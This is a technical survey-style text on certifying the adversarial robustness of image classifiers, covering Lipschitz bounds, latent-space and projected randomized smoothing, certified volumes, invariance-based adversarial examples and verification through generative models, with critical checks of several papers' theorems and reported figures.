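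Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. A matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is never smaller than its spectral norm. Multiplying W by its transpose squares the spectral norm, so the square root of the product's Frobenius norm is also an upper bound on the spectral norm of W. This bound is tighter because the multiplication makes the largest stretching factor stand out from the others. For the same matrix, the Frobenius norm is √5, or about 2.24. The bound falls to the square root of √17, or about 2.03, after one multiplication and to about 2.001 after another. The program can stop at any step and still have a valid bound, apart from rounding errors.

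Layer bounds fail for standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, because these layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. An attention layer multiplies parts of its input together, so its sensitivity grows with the size of the input. A finite constant exists if the inputs are bounded, as valid pixel values are, but it may be large. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

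### Estimates from sampled points

Another approach is to sample points near x and measure how fast the network's output changes there. CLEVER, a method by Tsui-Wei Weng and co-workers, does this for a classifier's scores. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the guide to a software library, describes how CLEVER samples random points in a ball around x and calculates the size of the gradient at each. CLEVER then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest gradient in the ball.

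The largest gradient sampled at random points isn't an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L, because the points can all miss a small steep region. Take an encoder with one input and one output that maps 0 to 0 and has slope 1 between −1 and 1, except for a strip from 0.1 to 0.1002 where the slope is 10,000. The strip covers 0.01% of the interval, so 1,000 random points all miss it about 90% of the time. When they do, every sampled gradient is 1, which suggests L = 1, and a latent radius of 0.5 converts to an input radius of 0.5. But the encoder maps the input 0.1002 to 2.1, far outside the certified latent region.

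Goodfellow (2018) makes this objection in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. A network with gradient masking has uninformative gradients almost everywhere even though its output still changes, for example because it first rounds its inputs to a few levels. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) responds with experiments in which CLEVER handles such networks, including Goodfellow's rounding example. These experiments support using CLEVER as an estimate, but they don't make it an upper bound.

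Sampling can fail even for a linear encoder. Suppose e multiplies the component of a 784-pixel image along one direction by 28 and discards all the others, so L = 28. A random change typically has only about 1/28 of its length in that direction, so the encoder leaves its length about the same. Only about one random change in 370 is stretched by a factor of more than 3, but an attacker can choose the direction that is stretched by 28.

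*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers* trains an encoder by sampling a noisy copy of each training image and penalising the encoder if the two latent points are more than L times as far apart as the images. The classifier then compares a latent point with stored examples of each class, called prototypes. The latent radius is half the difference between the point's distance to the nearest prototype of another class and its distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class. If those distances are 5 and 2, the radius is 1.5, because moving the point by r changes each distance by at most r.

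This latent radius is exact enough to use in a proof, but the encoder's L is only a training target, so the researchers call their results empirical. On MNIST, their combined model kept about 52.9% accuracy when an attack program could change each pixel by 0.20, while the models without the Lipschitz penalty failed almost completely. This is good evidence that the training helps, but it is a measure of accuracy under attack rather than certified accuracy.

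### Smoothing the encoder itself

Smoothing can also provide a guarantee for an encoder whose Lipschitz constant L is unknown. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) scales every latent point to length 1 and averages the encoder's output over many noisy copies of the input. It compares directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle.

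Let s be ½(1 + the average cosine between the outputs for x and for its noisy copies). For every input within ℓ2 distance ε of x, the cosine between the smoothed output there and the original output at x is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − ε/σ) − 1,

as long as Φ⁻¹(s) is greater than ε/σ. The proof treats the similarity to e(x) as a score between 0 and 1. Averaging any such score over Gaussian noise and applying Φ⁻¹ gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1/σ, whatever the encoder. With s = 0.95 and σ = 0.25, the cosine stays at or above 0.5 for changes up to 0.25 × (1.645 − 0.674), or about 0.24.

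A cosine of 0.5 still allows the latent direction to turn by 60 degrees, which can easily change the predicted class. The engineer must check that the classifier predicts the same class throughout this range. Xia and colleagues reduce the turning by training a denoiser in front of the encoder and a small correction network behind it, without changing the encoder. The deployed system must include the smoothing, and every noisy copy has to pass through the encoder, so this method loses the time saved by latent smoothing.

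### Gaussian mixtures in a pretrained latent space

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* assumes that the encoder has a local Lipschitz constant Lₓ around each input x and that the latent points of each class roughly follow a Gaussian distribution, which forms an ellipsoidal cloud. For class i, let μᵢ be the centre of the cloud, Σᵢ its covariance matrix, which describes its shape, and πᵢ the share of inputs in the class. The classifier chooses the class with the highest value of

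−(z − μᵢ)ᵀΣᵢ⁻¹(z − μᵢ) − log det Σᵢ + 2 log πᵢ.

The first term penalises distance from the centre, adjusted for the cloud's shape. The other terms account for the cloud's size and how common the class is.

Let m be the gap between the two highest scores at z = e(x), and let * mark the winning class. Moving z by a vector v changes the gap between the winner and class i by

2⟨Σᵢ⁻¹(z − μᵢ) − Σ*⁻¹(z − μ*), v⟩ + vᵀ(Σᵢ⁻¹ − Σ*⁻¹)v.

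Let c be the largest ℓ2 length of the difference inside the inner product over all other classes. Let b be the amount by which the smallest eigenvalue of any of the matrices Σᵢ⁻¹ − Σ*⁻¹ falls below zero, or zero if none does. A move of length r then reduces the gap by at most 2cr + br². Setting this equal to m and solving for r gives the latent radius

R = m / (√(c² + bm) + c).

Suppose two equally common classes have centres (0, 0) and (4, 0) and covariance I. The point (1, 0) has squared distances 1 and 9 from them, so the gap is 8. With c = 4 and b = 0, R = 8/(4 + 4) = 1, which is the exact distance to the boundary halfway between the centres.

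The input radius is R/Lₓ, but the printed theorem multiplies only the square root by Lₓ, not the final c. With Lₓ = 2, the correct radius in the example is 0.5, but the printed formula gives 8/(2 × 4 + 4) = 0.67. For Lₓ above 1, this error can make the claimed radius almost twice the correct one. The proof in the appendix puts Lₓ in the right place but includes an extra eigenvalue in the denominator.

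The theorem requires latent points to follow the Gaussian mixture exactly, but the radius doesn't depend on this. The calculation above uses the classifier's scores and assumes nothing about how latent points are distributed, so R is valid for any fitted centres and covariances. How well the Gaussian assumption holds affects how often the classifier is right and how many inputs get a useful radius.

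The paper measures how far the fitted mixture is from the true latent distribution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the divergence is at most κ, certified accuracy on the true latent points is at most √(κ/2) below its value on the fitted mixture. A divergence of 0.02 could lower certified accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. The proof includes certified points whether or not they are classified correctly, so it bounds the share of points certified, not certified accuracy in the usual sense. As evidence of a good fit, the paper reports that every class in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet passed Mardia's test, which looks for lopsidedness and unusual tails, but passing that test doesn't give a value for κ.

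The experiments use FARE-4, a version of the image encoder CLIP trained to resist attacks, followed by extra layers that produce 128 latent numbers. The table compares the certified accuracy reported at each ℓ2 radius with the best other result listed for that radius.

| Dataset and radius | Gaussian mixture method | Best other method listed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 78.2% | 60.2% |
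| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 45.7% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 31.1% | 42.2% |

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.14%. These would be strong results, particularly at radius 0.5, but the paper estimates Lₓ with CLEVER, so the input radii, unlike the latent radii, are not proven. The figures are better read as estimates of certified accuracy. Many of the competing figures come from randomized smoothing, which has a stated error probability, but CLEVER has no comparable bound on the probability that it underestimates Lₓ.

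On ImageNet, the method took 2.7 minutes per image, compared with 3.0 for ordinary randomized smoothing and 36.5 for the most accurate method in the table. Evaluating the formula for R takes very little time, so estimating Lₓ presumably takes most of the 2.7 minutes. With a proven upper bound on Lₓ, the input radii would be sound, but the bound would probably be larger than the estimate and so reduce the certified accuracy.

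## The shape and size of the certified input region

Dividing a latent radius by a Lipschitz constant gives a ball around x, but a latent proof covers more inputs than that ball contains. If g gives one class throughout a latent set T that includes e(x), the proof covers every input whose latent point lies in T. These inputs form the preimage of T:

e⁻¹(T) = all inputs y with e(y) in T.

To find out whether the proof covers a particular altered image, an engineer runs the encoder once and checks whether the result lies in T.

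### A ball extended along the discarded directions

For an encoder with k perpendicular components of length 1, let U be the matrix whose columns are the components, so that e(x) = Uᵀx. Suppose g keeps its class within ℓ2 distance R of e(x). Changing the input by v moves the latent point by Uᵀv, so h keeps its class for

all v with ‖Uᵀv‖₂ ≤ R.

The vector v equals Ua + w, where a = Uᵀv lists the change along each retained component and w is at right angles to all of them. The encoder maps w to zero, so the condition limits the length of a to R and puts no limit on w. The region is therefore a k-dimensional ball that extends infinitely along the n − k discarded directions. With three inputs, keeping two components gives an infinitely long cylinder, and keeping one gives the slab between two parallel planes.

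The earlier four-pixel encoder records z₁ = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) and z₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄). Suppose the classifier assigns class A when z₁ + z₂ exceeds 1. The input (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) has latent point (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.4/√2 = 0.28 from the boundary. A second input, (1.0, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), is 0.42 from the first, so it lies outside the ball of radius 0.28 around it. The certificate still covers the second input because both inputs have the same latent point.

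### Projected randomized smoothing

Samuel Pfrommer, Brendon Anderson and Somayeh Sojoudi combine this region with smoothing in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*. Their composite network handles an image as follows:

1. The encoder multiplies the image by Uᵀ, which gives k numbers.
2. The program makes many copies of this latent point and adds Gaussian noise to each.
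3. The decoder multiplies each noisy copy by U, which gives a full-size image.
4. A classifier labels the reconstructed images, and the most common class wins.

The columns of U are principal components of the training images, and Pfrommer and colleagues fine-tune the classifier for 20 epochs so that it adjusts to the reconstructions. Awasthi and colleagues used the same kind of smoothed classifier with a different projection. Pfrommer and colleagues add a description of the full certified input region and a lower bound on its volume.

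The latent radius R comes from the usual smoothing formula. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, explain why the formula still holds when the noisy copies are projected. The projection is a fixed step applied after the noise, and it is the same for the original input and the altered one, so the ordinary proof still applies.

Discarding some of the noisy copies is riskier, because the share discarded can change as the input moves. In a one-dimensional example from Khilji and colleagues, a program discards low-confidence copies and counts votes among the rest. The formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the class changes at a distance of 0.10. They also tested a published CIFAR-10 model with such a filter. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the invalid calculation reported 60.07% of images as certified, while a valid calculation for the same filtered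 classifier certified 32.02%. Smoothing without the filter certified 39.17%.

They prove that discarding copies is safe when the set of copies to keep is fixed and convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. This helps projected smoothing, where latent noise can produce reconstructions with pixel values outside the valid range. The latent points with valid reconstructions form a convex set, so a program could discard the others and still use the ordinary formula.

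### Bounding the volume

The region has infinite volume, so Pfrommer and colleagues measure only the part that contains valid images. They shift pixel values to run from −½ to ½, so the valid images form a cube of side 1 centred on mid-grey. The exact volume of the region's overlap with this cube is hard to compute in thousands of dimensions, so they fit a simpler shape inside the overlap.

For any radius r no larger than R, the images that share the latent point of x and lie in a smaller cube of side 1 − 2r form a flat slice of dimension n − k. The region consists of every image reached from this slice by a change of length up to r along the retained components. Such a change moves no pixel by more than r, so the region stays inside the full cube. The changes form a ball at right angles to the slice, so the region's volume is the product of the volumes of the slice and the ball.

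The volume of the slice comes from a theorem that Jeffrey Vaaler proved in 1979: a flat slice through the centre of a cube of side 1 has a volume of at least 1, measured in the slice's own dimension. In a square, for example, every line through the centre has a length of at least 1 inside the square. The slice through x usually misses the centre. Among all the points that share x's latent point, find the one whose most extreme pixel is closest to mid-grey, and let t be that pixel's distance from mid-grey. A cube of side 1 − 2r − 2t around that point fits inside the smaller cube, and the slice passes through its centre. The volume is therefore at least

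[π^(k/2) / Γ(k/2 + 1)] × r^k × (1 − 2r − 2t)^(n−k).

The factor in square brackets is the volume of a k-dimensional ball of radius 1, where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. A larger r enlarges the ball but shrinks the slice. The best r is the smaller of R and k(1 − 2t)/(2n).

For a two-pixel, mid-grey image and a single component that weights both pixels equally, t is 0. When R = 0.1, the region is a diagonal strip that covers 0.26 of the square. The bound gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.16, while a disc of radius 0.1 has an area of 0.03.

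Finding t requires solving a linear program, which took about 16 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 19 seconds per SVHN image. For ImageNet photographs, the program didn't fit in memory. The certificate doesn't depend on this calculation, because it uses the condition ‖Uᵀv‖₂ ≤ R, which is easy to check at any image size.

### The reported volumes

Pfrommer and colleagues kept 450 components for CIFAR-10 and 150 for SVHN. Each image in these datasets consists of 3,072 numbers. They compared their region with the ball from ordinary smoothing, with the regions from two methods designed for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, and with ellipsoids from *ANCER* (2021), which adjusts the noise for each image to maximise the certified volume. The volumes in the table are medians over correctly classified images.

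| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 log₁₀ volume | SVHN accuracy | SVHN log₁₀ volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected smoothing | 85.8% | −3175 | 91.4% | −1578 |
| Ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | −4377 | 92.6% | −4280 |
| ANCER | 87.4% | −3881 | 91.2% | −4031 |
| ℓ∞ smoothing | 85.4% | −6102 | 92.6% | −6171 |
| ℓ1 smoothing | 83.8% | −9573 | 93.0% | −9573 |

The ANCER volumes are overestimates. ANCER's noise depends on the image, so changing the image also changes the smoothed classifier, and the usual proof fails. ANCER fixes this by storing earlier inputs, which makes its outputs depend on the order in which images arrive. Pfrommer and colleagues left out this storage step and treated the resulting volumes as upper bounds.

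They also varied the number of components, k. On CIFAR-10, 620 components hold 99% of the variance. With 300 or more, accuracy at small volumes was about the same, and the certified volume grew as k fell. Very small values of k damage the images too much to classify. Their rule is to keep enough components for 95% to 99% of the variance and, if necessary, try a few values nearby. They consider the exact choice within that range unimportant. Even 1,500 random directions generally gave worse certificates than principal components.

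On CIFAR-10, the certified region has 10^1202 times the volume of the region from ordinary smoothing. This gain is less dramatic than it looks, because multiplying the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 2.46 increases its volume by the same factor. For SVHN, the equivalent radius multiplier is 7.6.

More seriously, these figures barely depend on how robust the classifier is. With 450 components, the best r in the volume formula is at most 450/6,144 = 0.073. For t = 0.4, which Pfrommer and colleagues treat as typical of natural images, it is 0.015. The median volume for ordinary smoothing corresponds to a ball of radius 0.5, and they report similar radii for projected smoothing, so the formula uses about 3% of the certified radius. A classifier certified at 0.05 would get the same volume as one certified at 0.5. With t = 0.4 and r = 0.015, the formula gives a log₁₀ volume of about −3160,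 close to the reported median of −3175. The true volume may be much larger and may well grow with R, but the reported figures mainly reflect k and t.

### Volume and worst-case radius

A change v of ℓ2 size up to R satisfies ‖Uᵀv‖₂ ≤ R, so the region contains the ball of radius R around x. It contains no larger ball centred on x, because a change slightly longer than R along any retained component leaves the region. If R is the exact distance from e(x) to the nearest latent point of another class, lifting that point gives an input about R away from x that h assigns to the other class, unless the lifted input has invalid pixel values. The extended region therefore gives the same guarantee as the ball against an attacker limited only by ℓ2 size. Pfrommer and colleagues call the smoothing behind orthogonal layers "highly conservative" in its estimate of the certified set, but a larger set with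 the same R would not improve the guarantee against this attacker.

Methods that add more noise to some pixels than to others have the same gap between volume and radius. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, certify an ellipsoid, and the radius that holds in every direction is its shortest half-axis. They also report the geometric mean of the half-axes, which measures volume. With half-axes of 0.1 and 2.5, the geometric mean is 0.5, but an attacker may succeed with a change just over 0.1. They describe the geometric mean as an auxiliary measure "instead of a formal guarantee", and they use a different training objective for each measure. One of their methods computes the noise from each image. Its proof holds the noise fixed at the value for the clean image, but a deployed system would receive only the altered image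 and compute the noise from that.

*ANCER* includes a stricter test, under which one certificate is better than another only if its region contains the other's. By that test, projected smoothing beats ordinary smoothing on an image only if its R is at least as large as the ordinary radius. Since the two methods have similar radii, this is probably true of only some images.

Volume also does not correspond to a realistic attack. The cube has volume 1, so a region's volume is the probability that an image with uniformly random pixels falls inside it. Such an image looks like static, and nobody needs a guarantee about it. A classifier can also score well on volume by ignoring its input. A constant classifier certifies the whole cube at every image, so its log₁₀ volume is 0, far above every entry in the table.

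### Attacks along the discarded directions

The extended region is most useful against an attacker who makes large changes along the discarded directions. To test whether ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to such changes, Pfrommer and colleagues attacked a network trained on noisy images, with no projection. They allowed only changes at right angles to the components that hold 99% of the variance on CIFAR-10, or 95% on SVHN. To succeed about as often as an unrestricted attack, this one needed a per-pixel limit roughly four times as large. Random changes of the same size succeeded much less often. Projected smoothing with fewer components is immune to changes at right angles to these components, whatever their size.

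The weakness is therefore real, and it is consistent with Melamed and colleagues' finding that training can't change the part of the weights outside the data's subspace. But an attacker who wants small pixel changes does better with the retained directions, which the projection does not remove. The fourfold difference is only approximate, because the restricted attack ran for 5 steps and the unrestricted one for 40.

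In another CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers limited the ℓ2 size of the change along the retained components and varied the size of the whole attack. The table shows accuracy on 500 images.

| Limit on retained change | Ordinary smoothing, attack size 8/255 | Ordinary smoothing, attack size 32/255 | Projected smoothing, either size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 59% | 79% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 50% | 69% |
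| 0.5 | 54% | 39% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 34% | 20% | 35% |

Projected smoothing is 15 to 20 points more accurate under the large attack. Under the small one, its lead is 1 to 4 points, which is close to the sampling error for 500 images. Projected smoothing's accuracy still drops from 79% to 35% as the attacker is allowed larger changes along the retained components, where the guarantee covers only changes up to R.

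### When a certified change alters the true class

Robustness to a change is harmful if the change alters the image's true class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies invariance-based adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that their true class changes but the network's answer does not. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that classifiers trained to resist small changes are more vulnerable to such inputs than ordinary classifiers.

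Tramèr and colleagues tested a published MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. A change this large can dim a white stroke to 0.6 and brighten the black background to 0.4, which leaves little contrast between them. For each of 100 digits, a program found the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it within the radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and 40 people labelled the altered images.

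The network gave the original label to 96% of the program's images but agreed with the people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the images altered by hand, it agreed with the people on 12%. The proof of robustness is mathematically correct, but the assumption that every image within the radius keeps its true class is wrong. Certified accuracy can't reveal this error because it compares the network's answers with the original labels.

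No choice of radius avoids the problem completely. Tramèr and colleagues show two changes of ℓ2 size 19 to a photograph of a goldfinch. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other is random noise that a viewer can hardly see. A classifier that ignores every change of that size misses the pineapple, but the noise may fool a classifier that is robust only to smaller changes. According to *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), no method at the time improved resistance to invariance-based examples while preserving resistance to ordinary ones.

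A region defined by a projection can fit the true classes better than a ball does. If the projection discards only irrelevant detail, the region allows large harmless changes while limiting meaningful ones to R. Tramèr and colleagues found a related benefit from training networks on slightly rotated and shifted digits. These networks agreed with people more often on the altered images, although those trained to resist large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended network.

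However, if the discarded directions affect the true class, the region contains inputs from other classes at every R, even R = 0. In the earlier example with two numbers per input, PCA keeps the brightness of the scene and discards the number that determines the class, so every certified region contains inputs from both classes.

Poor accuracy would expose that encoder, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee that an encoder has kept the right information. Tramèr and colleagues describe a toy dataset in which the sign of one feature defines the true class, and a second feature, always 1 or −1, nearly always has the same sign. An encoder that kept only the second feature could be right on 99% of test inputs and robust to any change smaller than 1 in that feature, yet it would ignore every change to the feature that defines the class. The number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is a similar feature,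 since it predicts the digit 8 fairly well without defining it.

The evidence for CIFAR-10 is moderately reassuring. Projection lowered accuracy by only two points, so the classifier lost little usable information. Pfrommer and colleagues say that a person can still easily classify their images after changes of up to 32/255 per pixel along the discarded directions, but they base this on a few displayed examples, not a study with human labellers. The certificate also covers much larger changes, as long as the pixel values stay valid. Low-variance components of photographs mostly hold fine detail, and adding strongly amplified detail from another photograph might make that photograph's outlines visible. Balestriero and LeCun's TinyImageNet results are another reason for caution, because low-variance components were better for classification than high-variance ones.

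An engineer can test this by changing images only along the discarded directions, in increasing amounts, and asking people to label them. If the labels start to change when pixels move by more than some amount c, the certificate should cover only the changes with ‖Uᵀv‖₂ ≤ R that move no pixel by more than c. This smaller certificate is still sound because the proof already covers every change in it. But larger changes along the discarded directions will still have no effect on h, even when they alter the true class. Correcting that requires an encoder that keeps the relevant directions, through either a larger k or training with class labels.

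## Proofs that cover only what a generative model can produce

The guarantees so far limit how far an input can move, either in every direction or only along the directions that an encoder keeps. Neither limit describes a person turning their head. Thousands of pixels then change by large amounts, but very few pixel changes of that size look like a turned head. Nobody has a formula for the set of such images, but a trained decoder can generate many of them, so an engineer can use the decoder to state the property. The engineer chooses a latent region T whose points decode to the same face at different angles, and asks a verifier to prove that

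f(d(z)) is the same class for every z in T.

### What the proof covers

This statement holds exactly when f assigns the same class to every image in d(T), the set of images that the decoder produces from T. It concerns the original network f, which can run without an encoder or decoder in front of it.

The proof does not cover a real photograph of the same scene unless the decoder can reproduce it pixel for pixel. It also does not cover a generated image after someone adds pixel noise. If a ReLU decoder turns 8 latent numbers into 5,120 pixels, d(T) has at most 8 dimensions, so it contains no full ball around any image, however small. This is why decoder search, described earlier, could not rule out attacks.

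The decoder usually comes from a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder and decoder trained together to reconstruct images. A training penalty pushes the latent points towards a simple distribution, such as a bell curve. This discourages gaps between the points, so a point between two encoded images usually decodes to a plausible image.

### Following a line through the decoder

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, verify a network that detects 40 facial attributes, such as "bald" and "young", while a face turns. Most over-approximating verifiers fail on this task because they enclose the images in a convex set, which has to contain the average of any two of its members. The average of a left-facing and a right-facing portrait is a double exposure. The researchers' method, ApproxLine, follows the turning face more closely:

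1. Encode a portrait and its mirror image, and join the two latent points with a straight line.
2. Pass the line through the decoder and the detector, one layer at a time. A linear layer keeps a line straight, but a ReLU layer bends it wherever a neuron's input changes sign. The program splits the line at those points, which gives a chain of straight pieces that is still exact.
3. When the chain becomes too long, enclose runs of short neighbouring pieces in boxes. This loses some precision but stays sound.
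4. At the output, check that the detector gives the same answer on every piece and every box.

If the answer changes along the line, the program can still bound the share of the line where the answer is correct. Each piece keeps a weight equal to the share of the original line it came from. In the researchers' worked example, a box of weight 0.6 lies entirely on the correct side and a piece of weight 0.4 crosses the boundary, so at least 60% of the line gets the correct answer. The bound is proven, but the percentage refers to points spread evenly along the latent line and doesn't measure how often each head position occurs in use.

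The experiments used 64 × 64 portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The decoder and detector together had nearly 100,000 neurons. For 100 pairs of portraits, the upper and lower bounds differed by less than 0.002 on average, and the calculation took under 30 seconds. Following every piece exactly often exhausted the graphics card's memory. As one head turned, at least 32 of the detector's 40 answers provably stayed the same. In another test, Mirman and colleagues added a moustache to one face by moving its latent point in a suitable direction. The detector's answers were provably constant for 30 attributes, including "bald" and "young". For "no beard", the answer was correct on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line.

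Even such a precise figure does not establish whether the detector mistook the moustache for a beard or the decoder drew some beard along with it. Mirman and colleagues recognise this ambiguity and note that an engineer can trust the decoder and test the detector, trust the detector and test the decoder, or trust neither and test only whether the two agree.

The guarantee doesn't account for reconstruction error. The evaluation shows reconstructions beside the originals but doesn't measure the difference. The main definition uses the detector's output on the reconstruction of the first portrait as the reference. If the decoder leaves out a pair of glasses, the detector can output "no glasses" along the whole line, and the result counts as perfectly consistent even though the person in the photograph wears glasses.

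### Taking the decoder out of the proof

Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, avoid this error by verifying f without the decoder. (An LVM, or latent variable model, is a generative model with a latent space.) Their method also saves the cost of verifying the decoder's layers. It has four steps:

1. Split f into its early layers, which turn an image into a list of features, and its remaining layers, called the task head.
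2. Attach a small invertible network, the encoding head, to the features. The early layers and the encoding head together form the encoder e. Train the encoding head with a decoder, as in a VAE.
3. Choose a latent set T that represents the change of interest.
4. Verify the network g that first undoes the encoding head and then applies the task head.

Write a for the early layers, b for the encoding head and c for the task head. Then e(x) = b(a(x)) and g(z) = c(b⁻¹(z)), so

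g(e(x)) = c(b⁻¹(b(a(x)))) = c(a(x)) = f(x).

The composite network is f itself, not a replacement classifier, so a proof about g on T applies to f on every real image whose latent point lies in T. The decoder is used only to help shape the latent space during training and to turn latent counterexamples into images.

The proof therefore doesn't cover reconstruction error. Hanspal and Lomuscio measure this error by the root-mean-square pixel error, with pixel values from −1 to 1, and by the FID score, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. For a classifier that labels CelebA portraits as male or female, the pixel error was 0.23 with 64 latent numbers and 0.04 with 392, but the number of proofs barely changed. The table gives this classifier's results on 100 portraits, each paired with its mirror image.

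| What the verifier examines | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Mean time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder, then f | 59 | 41 | 0 | 32.8 s |
| Deeper decoder, then f | 66 | 22 | 12 | 35.3 s |
| Decoder based on ResNet18, then f | 0 | 21 | 79 | no proofs |
| Encoding head, 64 latent numbers | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Encoding head, 392 latent numbers | 96 | 4 | 0 | 1.9 s |

The speedup is large, but the rows concern different properties. The first three cover generated images, while the last two cover sets of feature vectors inside f. Where the engineer splits f also matters. If the verified part were entirely linear, each class would occupy a convex region. A straight line between two points of the same class could never leave that region, so every such proof would succeed automatically. With 64 latent numbers, the verifier had only one nonlinear layer to examine, so most of f's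 computation on the image came before the verified part. The version with 392 latent numbers is better evidence because the verifier had to examine three nonlinear layers.

It is harder to know which real images the set T contains. Hanspal and Lomuscio try three kinds of set: a path between two latent points, a range along one coordinate trained to represent a change such as added glasses, and a box around one latent point. (Their formula for the path lets every coordinate move independently, which would describe a box, but the weak results on very small boxes suggest that the experiments used a path.) With 32 latent numbers, the largest boxes they could verify extended 0.01 from the centre in each coordinate, and fewer than 10% of attempts at that size succeeded.

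A path has no width, so a new photograph will almost never map exactly onto it. To see how close real intermediate views come, the researchers generated images of objects and signs in intermediate poses, encoded them, and measured their distance from the path. The distances were mostly small compared with those for an untrained latent space, but any distance above zero puts an image outside the proven set. Widening the path to include these images would give it width in every coordinate, and the verifier rarely managed to prove robustness over sets of that kind. Hanspal and Lomuscio state that they don't solve the problem of encoders that map relevant images outside T or irrelevant ones into it.

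Each latent counterexample the verifier finds is decoded into a picture, and f is run on that picture. For faces, only 34% of these pictures fooled f, because the decoder is not an exact inverse of the encoder. For traffic signs, 85% did. A short search near the verifier's latent point then raised the success rate to 100% for faces and 92% for signs. For faces, this search took a median of about three steps, compared with 174 for a search from scratch.

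### Polytopes for a driving controller

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) return to the decoder-first arrangement in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their method, SEVIN, verifies networks that steer a simulated car from 80 × 64-pixel greyscale camera images.

1. Train a VAE with 8 latent numbers on images from the driving simulator.
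2. Group the images by steering command, such as all those with a command between 0.1 and 0.4, and encode each group.
3. Keep the latent points within two standard deviations of the group's mean, and find the smallest convex polytope that contains them. A polytope is the equivalent of a polygon in any number of dimensions. The engineer can enlarge it slightly to include borderline cases.
4. Use α,β-CROWN to bound the lowest and highest values of f(d(z)) over the polytope, and check that both are permitted commands.

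Two safety properties forbid the controller from steering right on the left-turn polytope or left on the right-turn polytope. Three performance properties require the command to stay within the range that defines the group: −0.4 to −0.1, −0.1 to 0.1, or 0.1 to 0.4. To study brightness and motion blur, Parameshwaran and Wang train new VAEs on mixtures of clean and altered images and build new polytopes. The table shows how many of the five properties held for two controllers.

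| Images used to build the polytopes | NvidiaNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 5 | 5 |
| Brightness 80–120% | 4 | 5 |
| Brightness 60–140% | 4 | 5 |
| Brightness 50–150% | not reported | 3 |
| Blur over 1–2 pixels | 5 | 5 |
| Blur over 3–4 pixels | 4 | 5 |
| Blur over 5–6 pixels | not reported | 5 |

These counts come from the paper's results tables and don't match the accompanying text, in which NvidiaNet fails a property at both blur levels and ResNet18 fails at the strongest blur.

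Every successful SEVIN proof took less than two seconds. Direct verification of the two safety properties on ranges of pixel values took 3 to 5 seconds, roughly seven to eleven times as long as SEVIN took on the mildest brightness changes. Direct verification also succeeded in every case, so the experiment shows that the latent method is faster, but not that it can prove properties direct verification can't.

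The brightness results are weaker than their labels suggest. Brightness isn't an input to the verified network, and the labelled brightness range only determines which images the VAE learns from. The proof covers the images the decoder produces from the polytope, and these may not include every training image at every brightness in the range. A change this simple can be specified more directly by adding a layer in front of f that adjusts the brightness of a real image and letting the verifier vary the size of the adjustment. Hanspal and Lomuscio consider such specifications more precise for lighting changes and recommend latent ones mainly for changes that are hard to define mathematically.

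Parameshwaran and Wang define reconstruction error by its effect on steering, as the difference between f(d(e(x))) and f(x), and their target is about 1% of the size of the command. This measure is sensible because a blurred cloud doesn't matter if the steering stays the same. However, they assume that the error is small and leave it out of the verified bounds. If the error were at most 0.004 for every relevant image, a proof that generated images give commands between 0.1 and 0.4 would show only that real images give commands between 0.096 and 0.404. Even this adjustment needs a bound on the error over the whole region, which an average measured on a dataset doesn't provide.

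Their Theorem 1 states that the lowest command over the decoder's images equals the lowest value of f(d(z)) over the polytope. That is correct, but the proof then extends this result to the real images in the group, which fails because the decoder doesn't reproduce real images exactly.

The grouping step is also ambiguous. The text describes the steering commands as recordings of the simulator's autopilot, but the formula selects images by the controller's own output. If an engineer follows the formula, a left-turn image on which the controller steers right goes into the right-turn group, where steering right counts as correct.

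### How much such a proof is worth

The best argument for these specifications is that they describe changes that occur in use. A driving controller will certainly have to operate in dim light, but may never face an attacker who can set individual pixels. Hanspal and Lomuscio add that a proof covers every point of T, which testing cannot do.

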